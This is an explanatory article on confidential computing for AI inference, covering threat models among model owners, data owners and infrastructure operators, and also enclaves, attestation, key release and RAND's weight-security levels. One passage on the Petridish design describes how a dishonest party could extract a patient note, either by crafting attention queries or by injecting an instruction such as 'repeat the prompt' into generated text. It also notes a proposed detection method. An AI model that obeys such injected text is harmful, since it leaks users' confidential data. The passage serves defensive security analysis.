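# Model owners, data owners and infrastructure operators as mutual adversaries in confidential AI computing

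## Who are the parties, and what does hardware isolation do?

Confidential computing lets people run software on someone else's machine without letting the machine's owner read the data. The processor blocks the operating system and administrators from accessing the program's memory. It also signs a statement identifying the program it has loaded, so that a remote user can check it before sending any data. Confidential computing came late to large AI models because they run on graphics processors (GPUs). NVIDIA's Hopper generation brought the first commercial GPU protection of this kind, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues recount in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025).

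Inference means running a trained model on a new input. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, distinguishes three parties to inference. The model owner holds the rights to the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produces) and its architecture (the order in which the computer combines those numbers with an input). The data owner is the person or organisation whose prompts, files and outputs pass through the model. The infrastructure operator runs the physical machines and their host software.

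Suppose a hospital wants a model to turn patient notes into discharge letters. An AI company owns the model and runs it on machines rented from a cloud company. The hospital has to keep the notes secret from everyone else. The AI company wants to keep the model's weights secret because anyone who copies them can run the model without paying. The cloud company has no secrets of its own to protect in this arrangement, but according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, it wants to be able to assure the other two that it cannot read theirs.

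One organisation can hold more than one of these roles. The AI company may own its data centre, or the hospital may run the model on its own premises. Some cloud companies also sell inference, as Amazon does with its Bedrock service, and then the operator runs the serving software too. System designers decide which parties need protection from which others, and their decisions differ.

### Why the plaintext has to exist somewhere

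A model takes in a note as lists of numbers and multiplies them by its weights, layer after layer. One output of one layer is a sum of the form

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Every w belongs to the AI company, and every x derives from the hospital's note, directly in the first layer and through earlier results in later layers. The chip needs the actual values of both in the same place at the same time, because encrypting either one with ordinary encryption would make the product meaningless. So both secrets have to be in plaintext, meaning unencrypted, wherever the multiplication happens.

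Homomorphic encryption could in principle avoid this, because it lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that it was not yet fast or scalable enough for inference.

Common forms of encryption don't protect data while a model is processing it. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, which the AI company wrote for customers of its encrypted hosting product, distinguishes data in transit, data at rest and data in use. TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, protects the hospital's note on its way to the server, and disk encryption protects the weights file in storage. When the model runs, both are unencrypted in the machine's memory.

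Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, list what is exposed on an ordinary server: the prompt, the generated text, the weights, and the KV cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for the text so far. They also list who or what could access this data: the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), the host operating system, another tenant with enough privileges, or a person with physical access to the machine.

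This gives the ordinary hosted case, the baseline against which any protection counts:

- The hospital sees its own notes and the letters that come back. It does not see the weights.
- The AI company can read the weights and the notes, because its software receives the notes and feeds them to the model.
- The cloud company can read the weights and the notes, because it controls the machine that holds both.

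Hiding the weights from the hospital requires no extra protection. *SpliTEE* (2026), a research design for private inference, treats them as already hidden from the user wherever the model sits on a remote server, though it excludes attacks in which a user reconstructs a model from many prompts and answers. For the two companies, "can read" describes what they are able to do, even if contracts and access rules forbid it. The AI company may also offer zero data retention, a promise not to keep prompts and outputs once it has processed a request, but this does not remove its ability to read them.

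### Enclaves, virtual machines and GPUs

Hardware isolation is meant to stop infrastructure operators from reading the models and data on their machines. A trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave, is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the host's operating system and administrators cannot read. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the hardware also disables debugging features inside the enclave, such as breakpoints and traces, which would otherwise let an operator watch the program run, and it can produce signed proof of the code inside.

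Some TEEs hold a single process. The kind that matters most for AI services, called a confidential virtual machine, holds a whole virtual machine with its own operating system. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Gu and colleagues explain that each machine gets its own temporary key, and that a circuit in the processor's memory controller encrypts data on its way to memory and decrypts it on the way back. The cloud company still starts the machine, and no TEE prevents the company from shutting it down, but if the company dumps the machine's memory, it gets ciphertext.

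An isolated machine still has to exchange data with the outside. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, a TDX machine has private memory, which the hypervisor cannot read, and shared memory, which it can. All memory starts out private, and the software inside the machine decides which pages to share, mostly so that network cards and disks can reach them. That software must protect sensitive data itself, because the hardware will not stop it from writing an unencrypted patient note to a shared page.

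The GPU is the harder problem. It is a separate device at the other end of a link called PCIe, and the cloud company can attach a tap to that link. A confidential GPU therefore isolates its own memory, encrypts its traffic with the CPU and produces its own attestation evidence. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page names Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin as the generations that support the feature. None of this works alone. The GPU has to be paired with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, and a piece of the hospital's note then travels like this:

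1. When the machine starts, the driver inside the confidential virtual machine and a security processor on the GPU agree on a master secret, from which they derive a set of session keys.
2. The confidential virtual machine encrypts the piece of text and puts it in a staging buffer, a stretch of shared memory that the cloud company can see.
3. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory.
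4. The GPU does the arithmetic there. The result goes back the same way, encrypted before it leaves the protected region.

The weights take the same route when the model loads. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a newer alternative in which compatible CPUs and Blackwell GPUs encrypt the link itself, without using the buffer. It also reports that Blackwell encrypts the NVLink connections between GPUs, while Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves that traffic unencrypted, which matters for any model too big for one chip. Asad and Grunseid measured a throughput loss of about 1 to 3% from these protections on a well-configured Blackwell server.

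The notes and weights must be in plaintext inside the GPU's protected region, where a firewall guards them against the host. Gu and colleagues tested part of this firewall by reading the whole 16 MB window of control registers on an H100, a Hopper GPU. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned values. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 fields, 0.02% of the total, still returned values. NVIDIA has not published what those fields do.

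The same team found that the command traffic between driver and GPU has encrypted contents but mostly readable metadata, so a host can follow which operations have happened and reorder or repeat some of them. They could not rate the path that ordinary GPU programs use for their own data, including prompts and weights, because NVIDIA keeps that software closed. Asad and Grunseid partly checked this path on a Blackwell machine. While 8.25 GiB came back from the GPU, they counted decryption calls covering 8.44 GiB, about what one would expect if everything passes through the cipher.

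### One attestation, step by step

Without attestation, the hospital has only the cloud company's word that any of this hardware is switched on, because an ordinary virtual machine looks much the same over a network. Attestation provides a hardware-signed statement of which code is running in a TEE and in what configuration.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the standard terms. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, the verifier appraises that evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. One of the document's examples is a healthcare system that might refuse to send patient records to a system not known to be in a good state. The hospital is in the same position. With Intel TDX, the check works as follows.

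1. Measure. While the confidential virtual machine boots, the processor's TDX module records hashes of the firmware, the kernel, its start-up options and other components in special registers. A hash is a short fingerprint that comes out differently if a single byte of the input changes, and a measurement is a hash of this kind, taken of software in a TEE.
2. Sign. The hospital sends a random number. The machine requests a report from the TDX module that contains the measurements, the platform's security version and 64 bytes of the requester's choosing, where the random number goes, so that nobody can pass off last month's report as today's. Only the same physical machine can check this report, so an Intel enclave called the Quoting Enclave converts it into a signed "quote" that outsiders can check.
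3. Verify. The hospital, or a verification service that it trusts, follows the signature back to Intel's root of trust. A valid chain means that a genuine Intel processor produced the quote.
4. Compare. The verifier holds the measurements against reference values, the fingerprints that the hospital has approved beforehand. If they match, the expected software is running.

The GPU needs its own check. NVIDIA fuses a unique identity key into each chip at the factory, and the chip derives its signing key from a fused secret and the measurements of its firmware. According to Gu and colleagues, the verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root, using its own copy of the root certificate in case someone has tampered with the driver, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. It then downloads NVIDIA's list of reference values and compares them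 with the 64 measurement records in the GPU's report. A mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

The hospital still needs a way to send its notes to that machine and no other. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the signed statement also carries a public key, and only the enclave holds the matching private key. The hospital encrypts its notes with the public key, so the cloud company carries data that it cannot decrypt. Cohere sells a similar service, Model Vault Encrypted, with Intel Trust Authority as the outside verifier. The customer's software does not connect if the check fails.

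A match only identifies the program, which could still copy every note into a log file, so somebody has to read the code before approving its fingerprint. A party's attestation policy is the set of rules it uses to decide whether a given TEE may have its secret. Both the hospital and the AI company need one.

### How the weights get in

The AI company has to send its weights to the enclave through the cloud company's storage and network. To protect them on the way, it usually uses envelope encryption. The AI company encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a key-encryption key. The key-encryption key stays in a key management service (KMS), which uses or releases keys only under a set policy. The AI company can then keep the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key in ordinary cloud storage.

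When the enclave starts, it sends the KMS its attestation and the encrypted data key. The KMS checks the attestation against its policy, decrypts the data key, re-encrypts it to a temporary public key the enclave has just generated, and returns it. This exchange is called the key release. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that, as a side effect, reading the weights now requires permission under the policy rather than knowledge of a key. Anyone who can edit the policy can grant that permission.

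### The parties behind the other three

The hospital, the AI company and the cloud company also depend on other parties, most clearly the chip makers. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA put the identity keys into the silicon and later vouch for them, a role that Birkholz and colleagues call the endorser. NVIDIA also supplies the reference values for its own firmware. The hospital needs two of these firms because the CPU and the GPU are separate TEEs. Intel and NVIDIA offer a combined check so that a customer does not have to deal with two attestation services. If a chip maker signed for a fake device, none of the steps above would detect it.

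Another party is the key-release authority, which runs the KMS and controls its policy. It can be the AI company, the cloud company, the hospital or an outsider. The choice matters because a cloud company that runs the KMS for weights on its own machines can technically decrypt them, whatever the enclave does.

The writer of the serving software is the least visible of the three parties and probably the most powerful. Their program runs inside the enclave, receives the data key and the notes, and can read both secrets in plaintext. It is part of the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a secret to stay secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if one party builds the program alone, the others cannot be sure it has no extra function that leaks their data. In the hospital's case, the AI company is the natural author because it knows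 how to run its own model. The hospital would then be trusting code from one of the two companies it set out to keep away from its notes.

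## Whose secrets must be kept from whom?

The AI company's program can read the hospital's notes, which is a fault only if the hospital wanted to hide them from the AI company. Hospitals often give records to software suppliers under contract, and this one may want to hide its notes only from the cloud company. This decision is part of what security engineers call a threat model, a statement of who must not learn which secret and what those parties might do to get it. Without one, nobody can tell whether an enclave provides the protection it was meant to.

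The table below sets out five threat models. In all five, the model owner can read its own weights and the data owner can read its own prompts and outputs, so the table omits these cases. "Yes" means the design does nothing to stop a party from reading the secret.

| Case | Can the data owner read the weights? | Can the operator read the weights? | Can the model owner read prompts and outputs? | Can the operator read prompts and outputs? |
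|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights hidden from the cloud only | No | No | Yes, if it runs the service | Yes |
| Prompts hidden from the cloud only | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prompts hidden from the cloud and the model owner | No | Yes | No | No |
| Weights hidden from a customer who runs the machines | No | No (same party) | Only if its software can send them out | Yes (same party) |
| Every secret hidden from every other party | No | No | No | No |

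### The hospital in each case

**Weights hidden from the cloud only.** Suppose only the AI company is worried. It encrypts the weights so that they can be decrypted only inside an enclave, but this does not protect the hospital's notes. They arrive over TLS at the cloud company's server, which decrypts them and passes them to the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic remark that encrypting the notes again before they enter the enclave would be pointless, since the cloud company has already had access to them. In their version, the cloud company sees the notes and the AI company does not. If the AI company runs the service itself, both can see them.

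Some systems hide prompts only from the cloud provider. A hospital using one encrypts its notes so that only the AI company's confidential virtual machine can decrypt them. *Confidential Prompting* (Li, Gim and Zhong, 2024) calls this the standard approach and gives Azure's confidential inference as an example. The AI company still receives the notes in plaintext, so the hospital has to trust it completely. The hospital also has to trust that no other customer can exploit a bug in the serving software to read its prompts.

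Keeping the cloud company out also takes some care, because it may supply part of the software inside the virtual machine. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), which describes a prototype for private chat, concludes that a user needs either virtual-machine code that is open to inspection or their own virtualization stack and a trusted operating system. The weights could sit unencrypted in the cloud company's storage. If the AI company objects, it can encrypt them as well and hide both secrets from the cloud company.

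**Prompts hidden from the cloud and the model owner.** The hospital might want to hide its prompts from the AI company even if it thinks the company is honest, because a court can order a company to hand over whatever it can read. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes how the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit forced OpenAI to hand over 20 million user chats.

The hospital's notes go into the same kind of enclave as before, but now something has to stop the program inside from passing them back to the AI company. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a product for this case. The product is meant to stop the infrastructure provider, the serving layer, the model provider and Cohere itself from reading requests, which they could ordinarily do. The document doesn't promise to hide the weights.

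**Weights hidden from a customer who runs the machines.** Now suppose the hospital puts the servers in its own basement so that the notes never leave the building. It has the administrator passwords and can open the servers, so the AI company has to treat its customer as a possible thief of the weights.

Google sells its Gemini models this way. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the customer buys and maintains the hardware, while Google supplies and manages the software. Google Cloud's *How it works* specifies a Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs and requires a constant internet connection for attestation. If the machine loses contact with Google for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the confidential virtual machines shut down until contact returns. A hospital that lost its connection would therefore be unable to use the model to write discharge letters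 after half an hour, even though the model and the notes are both in its basement.

Model providers must also keep their secrets from application developers. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the application developer handles prompts and logging but must not hold the model provider's keys or unencrypted weights.

*Tyche* (2025), a research design for isolating programs in the cloud, covers the case where each party's secrets must be hidden from every other party. The hospital doesn't trust the AI company or the cloud company with its notes, and the AI company doesn't trust the hospital or the cloud company with its model weights. The cloud company trusts neither of them because it is running strangers' programs on its machines.

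Tyche protects the weights by putting the AI company's program in memory that neither the cloud company nor the surrounding virtual machine can read. The virtual machine controls every route out of that memory, so the program can't leak the notes. The AI company and the owner of the notes must both check this setup before trusting it with their secrets. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* calls this mutual attestation.

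Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest a case that the table does not cover, in which the owner of a model with dangerous capabilities may want to isolate the weights from the start of training so that even the owner cannot access them directly.

### Confidential data and confidential models

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the subject into two aspects. In the confidential-data aspect, only the data owner and the model can read or alter the inputs and outputs, including anything the service fetches from storage, a cache or an outside tool. In the confidential-model aspect, only the inference service can access the weights and architecture. A system can have either aspect or both, but each needs its own design because the data and the model enter the enclave by different routes.

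The aspects identify which secret is protected, but not from whom. An AI company needs the confidential-model aspect both when it rents machines from a cloud company and when it ships its model to the hospital's basement, but it is hiding the model from the cloud company in the first case and from the hospital in the second. Similarly, a service can offer confidential data while the AI company can still read the notes.

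To keep the AI company out, the hospital should be able to verify which program handles its notes and audit where they go, but the guide marks this requirement as optional. Without it, the notes may still be safe, but the hospital has to take the AI company's word for it. The guide does require the equivalent check for the weights: the model owner must be able to confirm that the program receiving them is one it has authorised.

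The same choice arises without special hardware. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025), which uses homomorphic encryption, describes systems that encrypt the weights and systems that encrypt the queries. Whether the model on the server is encrypted depends on whether its owner agrees to share it with the server.

### When one company fills two roles

An AI company that runs its own hardware has no outside operator to hide the weights from. Because the company is both operator and model owner, hiding prompts from one also hides them from the other, so the two prompt cases in the table become one. Google describes its Private AI Compute service as an arrangement of this kind, in which Gemini models run on Google's own TPU chips and user data stays inside a protected environment. OpenAI is working towards something similar, and its job advertisement *Software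 Engineer, Private Computing* gives the team's aim as keeping users' data private "even from OpenAI". On 25 November 2026, OpenAI announced an early test of its private inference feature with a small group of customers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026).

When the same company owns the model and operates the infrastructure, the weights can stay outside the TEE. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the hospital its own confidential virtual machine, which handles every step that doesn't need the weights. The virtual machine disguises the intermediate results before sending them to an ordinary GPU for the rest. The weights sit unprotected on that GPU, so if a separate cloud company operated it, that company could copy them.

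A merger of roles also leaves the hospital with fewer independent companies to rely on. Google designs both the model and the TPUs, so no outside chip maker vouches for the hardware as NVIDIA would for its GPUs. For the initial release, Google had an external auditor validate the design. The roles are separating again in Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Google Cloud describes running it on Google's machines, with Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, so Apple is no longer the only operator of the service it designed.

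When the customer, here the hospital, owns and operates the machine, the notes don't need protection from the operator. The remaining risk to them is the AI company's software, which runs inside the building and, in Google's product, needs a permanent connection to the outside.

When a model's weights are public, only the user's data must be kept secret. jer and extro (2026), in *confidential processing*, describe a journal app that sends some work to Azure when the user's computer is too weak for it. Azure runs the same model the user could have run at home, so only the journal entries need hiding. Umbra sends prompts to strangers' Macs, and its *Threat model* assumes that their owners fully control the machines and may be hostile. Although the models are public, Umbra fixes a hash for each model file so that a Mac's owner cannot substitute another one.

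If the weights are public, the hospital could also rent a confidential virtual machine and load the model itself. Li and colleagues point out that doing this with a proprietary model would give the hospital the weights. This approach is expensive in either case because every customer needs a separate copy of the model. A model with 13 billion parameters takes up 26 GB at two bytes per parameter, so an 80 GB H100 has room for only three copies.

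### Similar hardware, opposite purposes

Systems described as "running in a TEE" can protect different parties' secrets. Cohere's service uses a confidential virtual machine and an NVIDIA GPU to hide the customer's prompts from Cohere. Google's on-premises Gemini also uses confidential virtual machines and NVIDIA GPUs, but in that case Google's weights need protection from the customer.

Product descriptions can be vague about who the secrets are protected from. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* advertises a guide with the words "Protect model weights and prompt data in use", which covers both secrets without identifying anyone they are protected from. Google Cloud describes another product, Confidential Space, as protecting data "from all parties involved", which is much closer to the last row of the table.

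It is more useful to ask who receives the attestation and can act on it. That is the customer for Cohere's service and Google for the on-premises Gemini.

The hospital usually can't choose its own row of the table, because the seller largely decides which threat model applies and the hospital can only accept it or go elsewhere. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of the security of hosted language models, 50 of which proposed defences. Customers or application developers could adopt 20 of those defences by themselves, but none of the 20 was a cryptographic or hardware protection against the provider. Those protections require the provider to run the protocol, or to switch on the TEE and let the customer verify it.

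### Malicious parties and curious ones

The table shows what each party may read, but not how far a party might go to read more. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat each party as a threat actor to the others, and assume that a threat actor controls everything outside the TEE, including the machine that hosts it, the network and the storage. The hospital can make this assumption without thinking badly of the cloud company, because a hacker who takes over an administrator's account, or a single dishonest employee, could gain the same control.

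Many research papers assume a milder adversary, an honest-but-curious (or semi-honest) party that follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn whatever it can from the data it handles. *SpliTEE* assumes this of the company running the GPU, which can watch every computation there, though the GPU carries them all out as specified. Huang and colleagues assume it of both the cloud and its customer. Li and colleagues assume a malicious cloud company and an honest-but-curious model provider that may collude with some users.

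The usual defence of this assumption is commercial. Huang and colleagues argue that a cloud provider depends on its customers' trust and would lose it if anyone detected tampering. That is plausible for a large company whose customers can check its work, but the fear of losing trust only deters tampering that somebody is likely to notice. The AI company has less reason to rely on this argument for a server in the hospital's basement, where it cannot see what the staff do to the machine.

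Li and colleagues' own system, Petridish, shows what an active cheat could do. It keeps the hospital's prompt in one process and the AI company's text generator in another. For each new token (a word or part of a word), the generator sends a query Q at each layer of the model, and the hospital's process sends back

A = softmax(QKᵀ)V

K and V are tables of intermediate results with one row for each token of the prompt. Softmax turns the match between Q and each row of K into positive weights that add up to one. A is therefore a weighted average of the rows of V. Averaging over a long patient note normally loses too much information for anyone to reconstruct the note.

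But a dishonest generator can choose Q. If it finds a query that matches one row of K far better than the others, that row gets nearly all the weight, and A nearly equals the stored values for a single token. Li and colleagues accept that their argument does not cover a maliciously chosen Q. They think a more promising attack would be to slip an instruction such as "repeat the prompt" into the generated text, so that the model outputs the note. Both attacks break the agreed procedure, so they fall outside the honest-but-curious assumption. Li and colleagues suggest that the hospital's process could detect injected instructions by watching for sudden shifts in the model's attention.

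A party that departs from the procedure can also do harm without learning anything. In Huang and colleagues' design, the GPU's operator could return the wrong numbers, and the hospital might get a discharge letter with the wrong dose. Their analysis excludes a fully malicious cloud, side-channel attacks (which infer secrets from clues such as timing), physical attacks, supply-chain compromises and denial of service.

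A provider could also run a cheaper model than the one the hospital is paying for, or overstate the number of tokens used. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit in which Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine commercial providers serving Llama models in mid-2024. At 11 of them, the distribution of outputs differed from that of the weights Meta had released. This does not prove deceit, since a provider might have compressed the model to save memory or set it up incorrectly. But a hospital that assumes its provider is honest would have no reason to check for such differences.

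Even the severe threat models do not cover every attack. Umbra's includes a hostile owner who has physical possession of the Mac, but not one who exploits an unpatched flaw in the operating system's kernel or destroys the machine to probe its memory. Cohere likewise lists side channels and deep physical access among the risks its design does not fully remove.

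## How can weights run on machines their owner does not trust?

Weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use once stolen. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. RAND, a US research organisation, notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that someone who stole a model's weights would need only its architecture and enough computing power to run it, which RAND estimates would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. An AI company that rents servers still needs its weights in plaintext on somebody else's GPU, so it sends them encrypted and arranges for the key to go only to an enclave that has passed the company's checks.

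### From the AI company to the GPU

The weight delivery described below follows the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The operator is a cloud company, and the weights go to a confidential GPU.

1. The AI company applies envelope encryption to the weights on its own machines. The cloud company sees nothing at this stage.
2. The AI company uploads the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key to ordinary cloud storage. The cloud company can see the size of the file, which gives a rough idea of the number of parameters. It can also keep a copy in case the key leaks or somebody breaks the cipher years later.
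3. The cloud company starts the enclave from an image that contains the serving program. It can normally read the whole image, so the program must not contain any of the AI company's secrets. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader that works with many different models. If the cloud company alters the program, the measurement changes.
4. The program generates a fresh pair of keys and puts the public one in its attestation. The enclave has no network connection of its own, so the cloud company relays its messages to the KMS. They travel inside an encrypted connection, and the cloud company sees only when they pass and where they go.
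5. The KMS checks the attestation against the AI company's policy. The cloud company can tell whether the check succeeded from what the enclave does next.
6. The KMS releases the data key, encrypted with the enclave's public key. The cloud company carries this message too, but cannot open it.
7. The enclave fetches the encrypted weights and decrypts them in its private memory. The cloud company can watch the enclave read the file, but cannot see the result.
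8. The enclave sends the weights to the GPU over their encrypted channel. The cloud company sees ciphertext on the link, the amount of data, and the readable command metadata that Gu and colleagues found.

In symbols, let W be the weights, D the data key that encrypts them and K the key-encryption key that encrypts D. The enclave's fresh keys are P, which is public, and S, which is private. Writing E_D(W) for "W encrypted with D", the cloud company handles three ciphertexts:

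E_D(W), E_K(D) and E_P(D)

To read the weights, the infrastructure operator needs the key that decrypts them. To get that key, it needs either the key management service's master key, which never leaves the service, or the enclave's secret key, which never leaves the enclave.

The fresh public key stops a dishonest administrator from misusing a genuine attestation. The administrator could start a genuine enclave, take its attestation and send it to the KMS from another machine, and every signature would be valid. But the KMS encrypts its reply with the public key in the attestation, so only the enclave can decrypt it. If the administrator swaps in a different public key, the signature no longer matches.

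The scheme still depends on careful configuration. Many enclaves have a debug mode that lets the operator watch the program run. If the AI company's policy releases the key to an enclave in this mode, the operator can probably get the weights out.

Step 8 also varies with the hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which the accelerator (the GPU or a similar chip) produces its own attestation and obtains the key itself, so the CPU only forwards ciphertext and needs no enclave. If the accelerator has no confidential mode, a designer can reserve it for the CPU's enclave, but the weights then cross the link between the two chips unencrypted, and the guide warns that this arrangement is not fully secure.

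The largest models need many GPUs, so their weights and intermediate results may pass between chips. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every link among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. It was the first system to extend confidential computing to a whole rack.

### When the operator is a cloud company

A cloud company that cannot read the weights still has a lot of control over the machines they run on. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the company's administration interfaces can be used to shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a customer's services, including their security policies. They suggest that the company restrict its staff's access to these interfaces and leave its management software out of the customer's virtual machines.

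Outsiders have difficulty checking such restrictions. Amazon says it designed its Nitro servers to give its operators no access, and it includes this promise in its service terms. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and published its findings in 2023. An AI company therefore has more than Amazon's word, but it still has to trust NCC Group and assume that Amazon has kept to the design since.

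Another approach is to remove the cloud company's software from the server. On 21 October 2026, NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). A bare-metal server is one that a customer rents whole, without the cloud company's hypervisor. NVIDIA's version lets AI developers manage their own software on such servers while hardware isolation and attestation protect the model and data. The cloud company still controls the building and can turn the servers off.

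### When the operator is the customer

If the hospital runs the model in its own data centre, it can see everything the cloud company could see in the delivery above. It also knows every prompt and answer, so it can compare them with the timing and size of the encrypted traffic. The hospital controls whatever the enclave receives from outside, too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a hostile host could pose as a server and exploit bugs in the enclave's software, such as the code that looks up internet addresses or contacts the KMS.

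NVIDIA says its 2026 reference architecture, a design for other companies to adapt, protects both the model and the customer's data when a model runs on machines its owner does not trust. NVIDIA compares this design with the two usual arrangements. Selling access over the internet protects the AI company's model but not the customer's data, while running an open-weight model on the customer's machines protects the data but uses weights that are already public. The design comes in one version for confidential virtual machines and another for Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a cluster of machines.

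In the virtual-machine version, the AI company builds and signs the whole image. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* limits the contents to the inference server and the software it needs to start, attest itself and use the GPU. Remote and interactive login are disabled, so the hospital's administrators cannot log in and copy the weights. The encrypted weights can be delivered inside the image or separately.

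NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* divides the work between the AI company and the hospital. The AI company loads its keys and release policy into a KMS on the hospital's premises, so it matters who administers that KMS. The hospital prepares the firmware, switches on the GPU's confidential mode and starts the virtual machine. Once the machine passes attestation, the KMS releases the key and the model starts accepting requests.

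This slows maintenance, because a new driver or a changed start-up file alters the measurements, and the machine gets no production key until someone approves the new ones.

The design can work without an internet connection. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* tells sites without network access to store the GPU's reference values in advance. A hospital using this option would not lose its model after half an hour offline, unlike one using Google's on-premises Gemini. But the AI company gives up one way to shut the model down remotely.

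NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out what each party may and may not do in the Kubernetes version. It calls the model owner the "model provider" and the infrastructure operator the "platform operator". Payloads are prompts and outputs.

| Party | Trusted for | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Defining the approved program and protecting its model | Administering the customer's infrastructure, the customer's data stores, platform logs |
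| Enterprise data owner | Deciding what data may enter and what the service may log or keep | Unencrypted weights, model keys, model internals |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Correct isolation, verifiable measurements, patches, enforcing key release | Unencrypted weights, payloads, or running the platform, unless a contract says otherwise |
| Platform operator | Availability, correct scheduling, logs without sensitive payloads | Unencrypted weights, model keys, decrypted memory |
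| Application developer | The application's behaviour, authorisation and logging | Model keys, unencrypted weights |
| Key-release authority | Enforcing the release policy and keeping an audit trail | Administering the cluster or its machines, by default |
| End user | Sending authorised inputs | Model internals, administrative control |

The hospital is both the enterprise data owner and the platform operator here. Its doctors are the end users, and it may also write the application. None of these roles gives it access to the weights.

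NVIDIA acknowledges several threats that the design does not stop. The model provider could supply a malicious image, an attacker could exploit a flaw in the inference code, the application could log prompts, or an administrator of the attestation or key-release service could be compromised. The design also does not protect against side channels or physical attacks, even though a customer with its own data centre has extensive physical access to the machines.

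Denial of service is outside it too. The platform operator can delete the program, block its network or refuse to run it. This matters less when the machine is in the hospital's basement than when it is in a cloud, because the hospital would only be switching off the model it uses. A cloud company could cut off both the AI company and the hospital.

### Why the program can still read the notes

NVIDIA's introduction to the architecture says that the model provider does not see the inputs or outputs. This is true only if the AI company's program does not leak them. The AI company chose everything in the image, including the inference server that decrypts the hospital's notes.

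Attestation does not help the hospital much here, because the AI company approved the measurements. If the company included a function that copies the notes, the image will still pass every check.

The table hints at this problem. It lists payloads among the things the software supplier is not trusted with, but its list for the model provider includes only infrastructure, stored data and logs, not the prompts in the running program.

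The hospital's best defence is its control of the network. NVIDIA gives the data owner authority over outgoing connections, logs and retention. If the hospital blocks all outgoing traffic except the answers to its doctors, a malicious program can read the notes but has almost nowhere to send them. The program could still write them to a log that the hospital later passes to the AI company's support team.

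When a cloud company operates the machines, the hospital doesn't have this defence, because the AI company rents the machines and decides what its program may connect to.

The hospital could ask to inspect the program, but the AI company has a reason to refuse, because NVIDIA's architecture is meant to give the company exclusive control of its source code. NVIDIA thinks the parties can usually agree on signed software, permitted network routes and logging rules without reviewing each other's source code, though it accepts that high-assurance deployments may need a source review or an outside audit.

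### RAND's security levels 4 and 5

NVIDIA's design is meant for commercial deployments. RAND studied how to protect weights from much more capable thieves. After interviewing 32 experts, it defined five security levels based on the attackers each should withstand. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed hacking groups. Level 5 should withstand the few operations that the most capable states make their top priority.

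For models that need either level, Pattern Labs and Anthropic report, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing when it is available, with these assurances:

- The TEE has protection against physical attacks.
- The TEE itself generates the key that encrypts the weights, and stores it.
- The code inside the TEE is fixed in advance, audited and signed, and the audit confirms that it does not leak the weights.

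The delivery described earlier fails RAND's requirement for keys because the AI company creates the data key before any enclave exists. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that this requirement effectively calls for a KMS inside the enclave, which is difficult to build because an enclave without permanent storage would lose its key whenever it restarted. NVIDIA's architecture fails the same requirement, and NVIDIA does not claim that it resists physical attacks. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential GPUs lacked physical protection.

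Level 4 also includes many measures besides an enclave. RAND wants the weights in a physically separate installation and suspects that standard cloud services cannot provide one. It considers any cloud arrangement insufficiently secure unless the AI company's hardware has at least a separate room.

RAND also proposes that hardware limit how much data can leave the installation, for example to 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model, that would be 50 GB a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second. At roughly four bytes per token, all users would share about 400 tokens a second. RAND says the right limit needs more research, and its experts argued heatedly. Some thought such limits were very useful and compatible with normal use, while others expected them to be ineffective and to severely harm legitimate users.

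For level 5, RAND favours a device modelled on the hardware security module (HSM), which stores a cryptographic key and uses it without revealing it. The device would hold an entire model and could run it and fine-tune it within limits, but the hardware would prevent it from outputting the weights. At level 4, this restriction depends on signed code, so someone who could get bad code audited and signed might remove it. The alternative for level 5 is to keep the weights on a completely isolated network.

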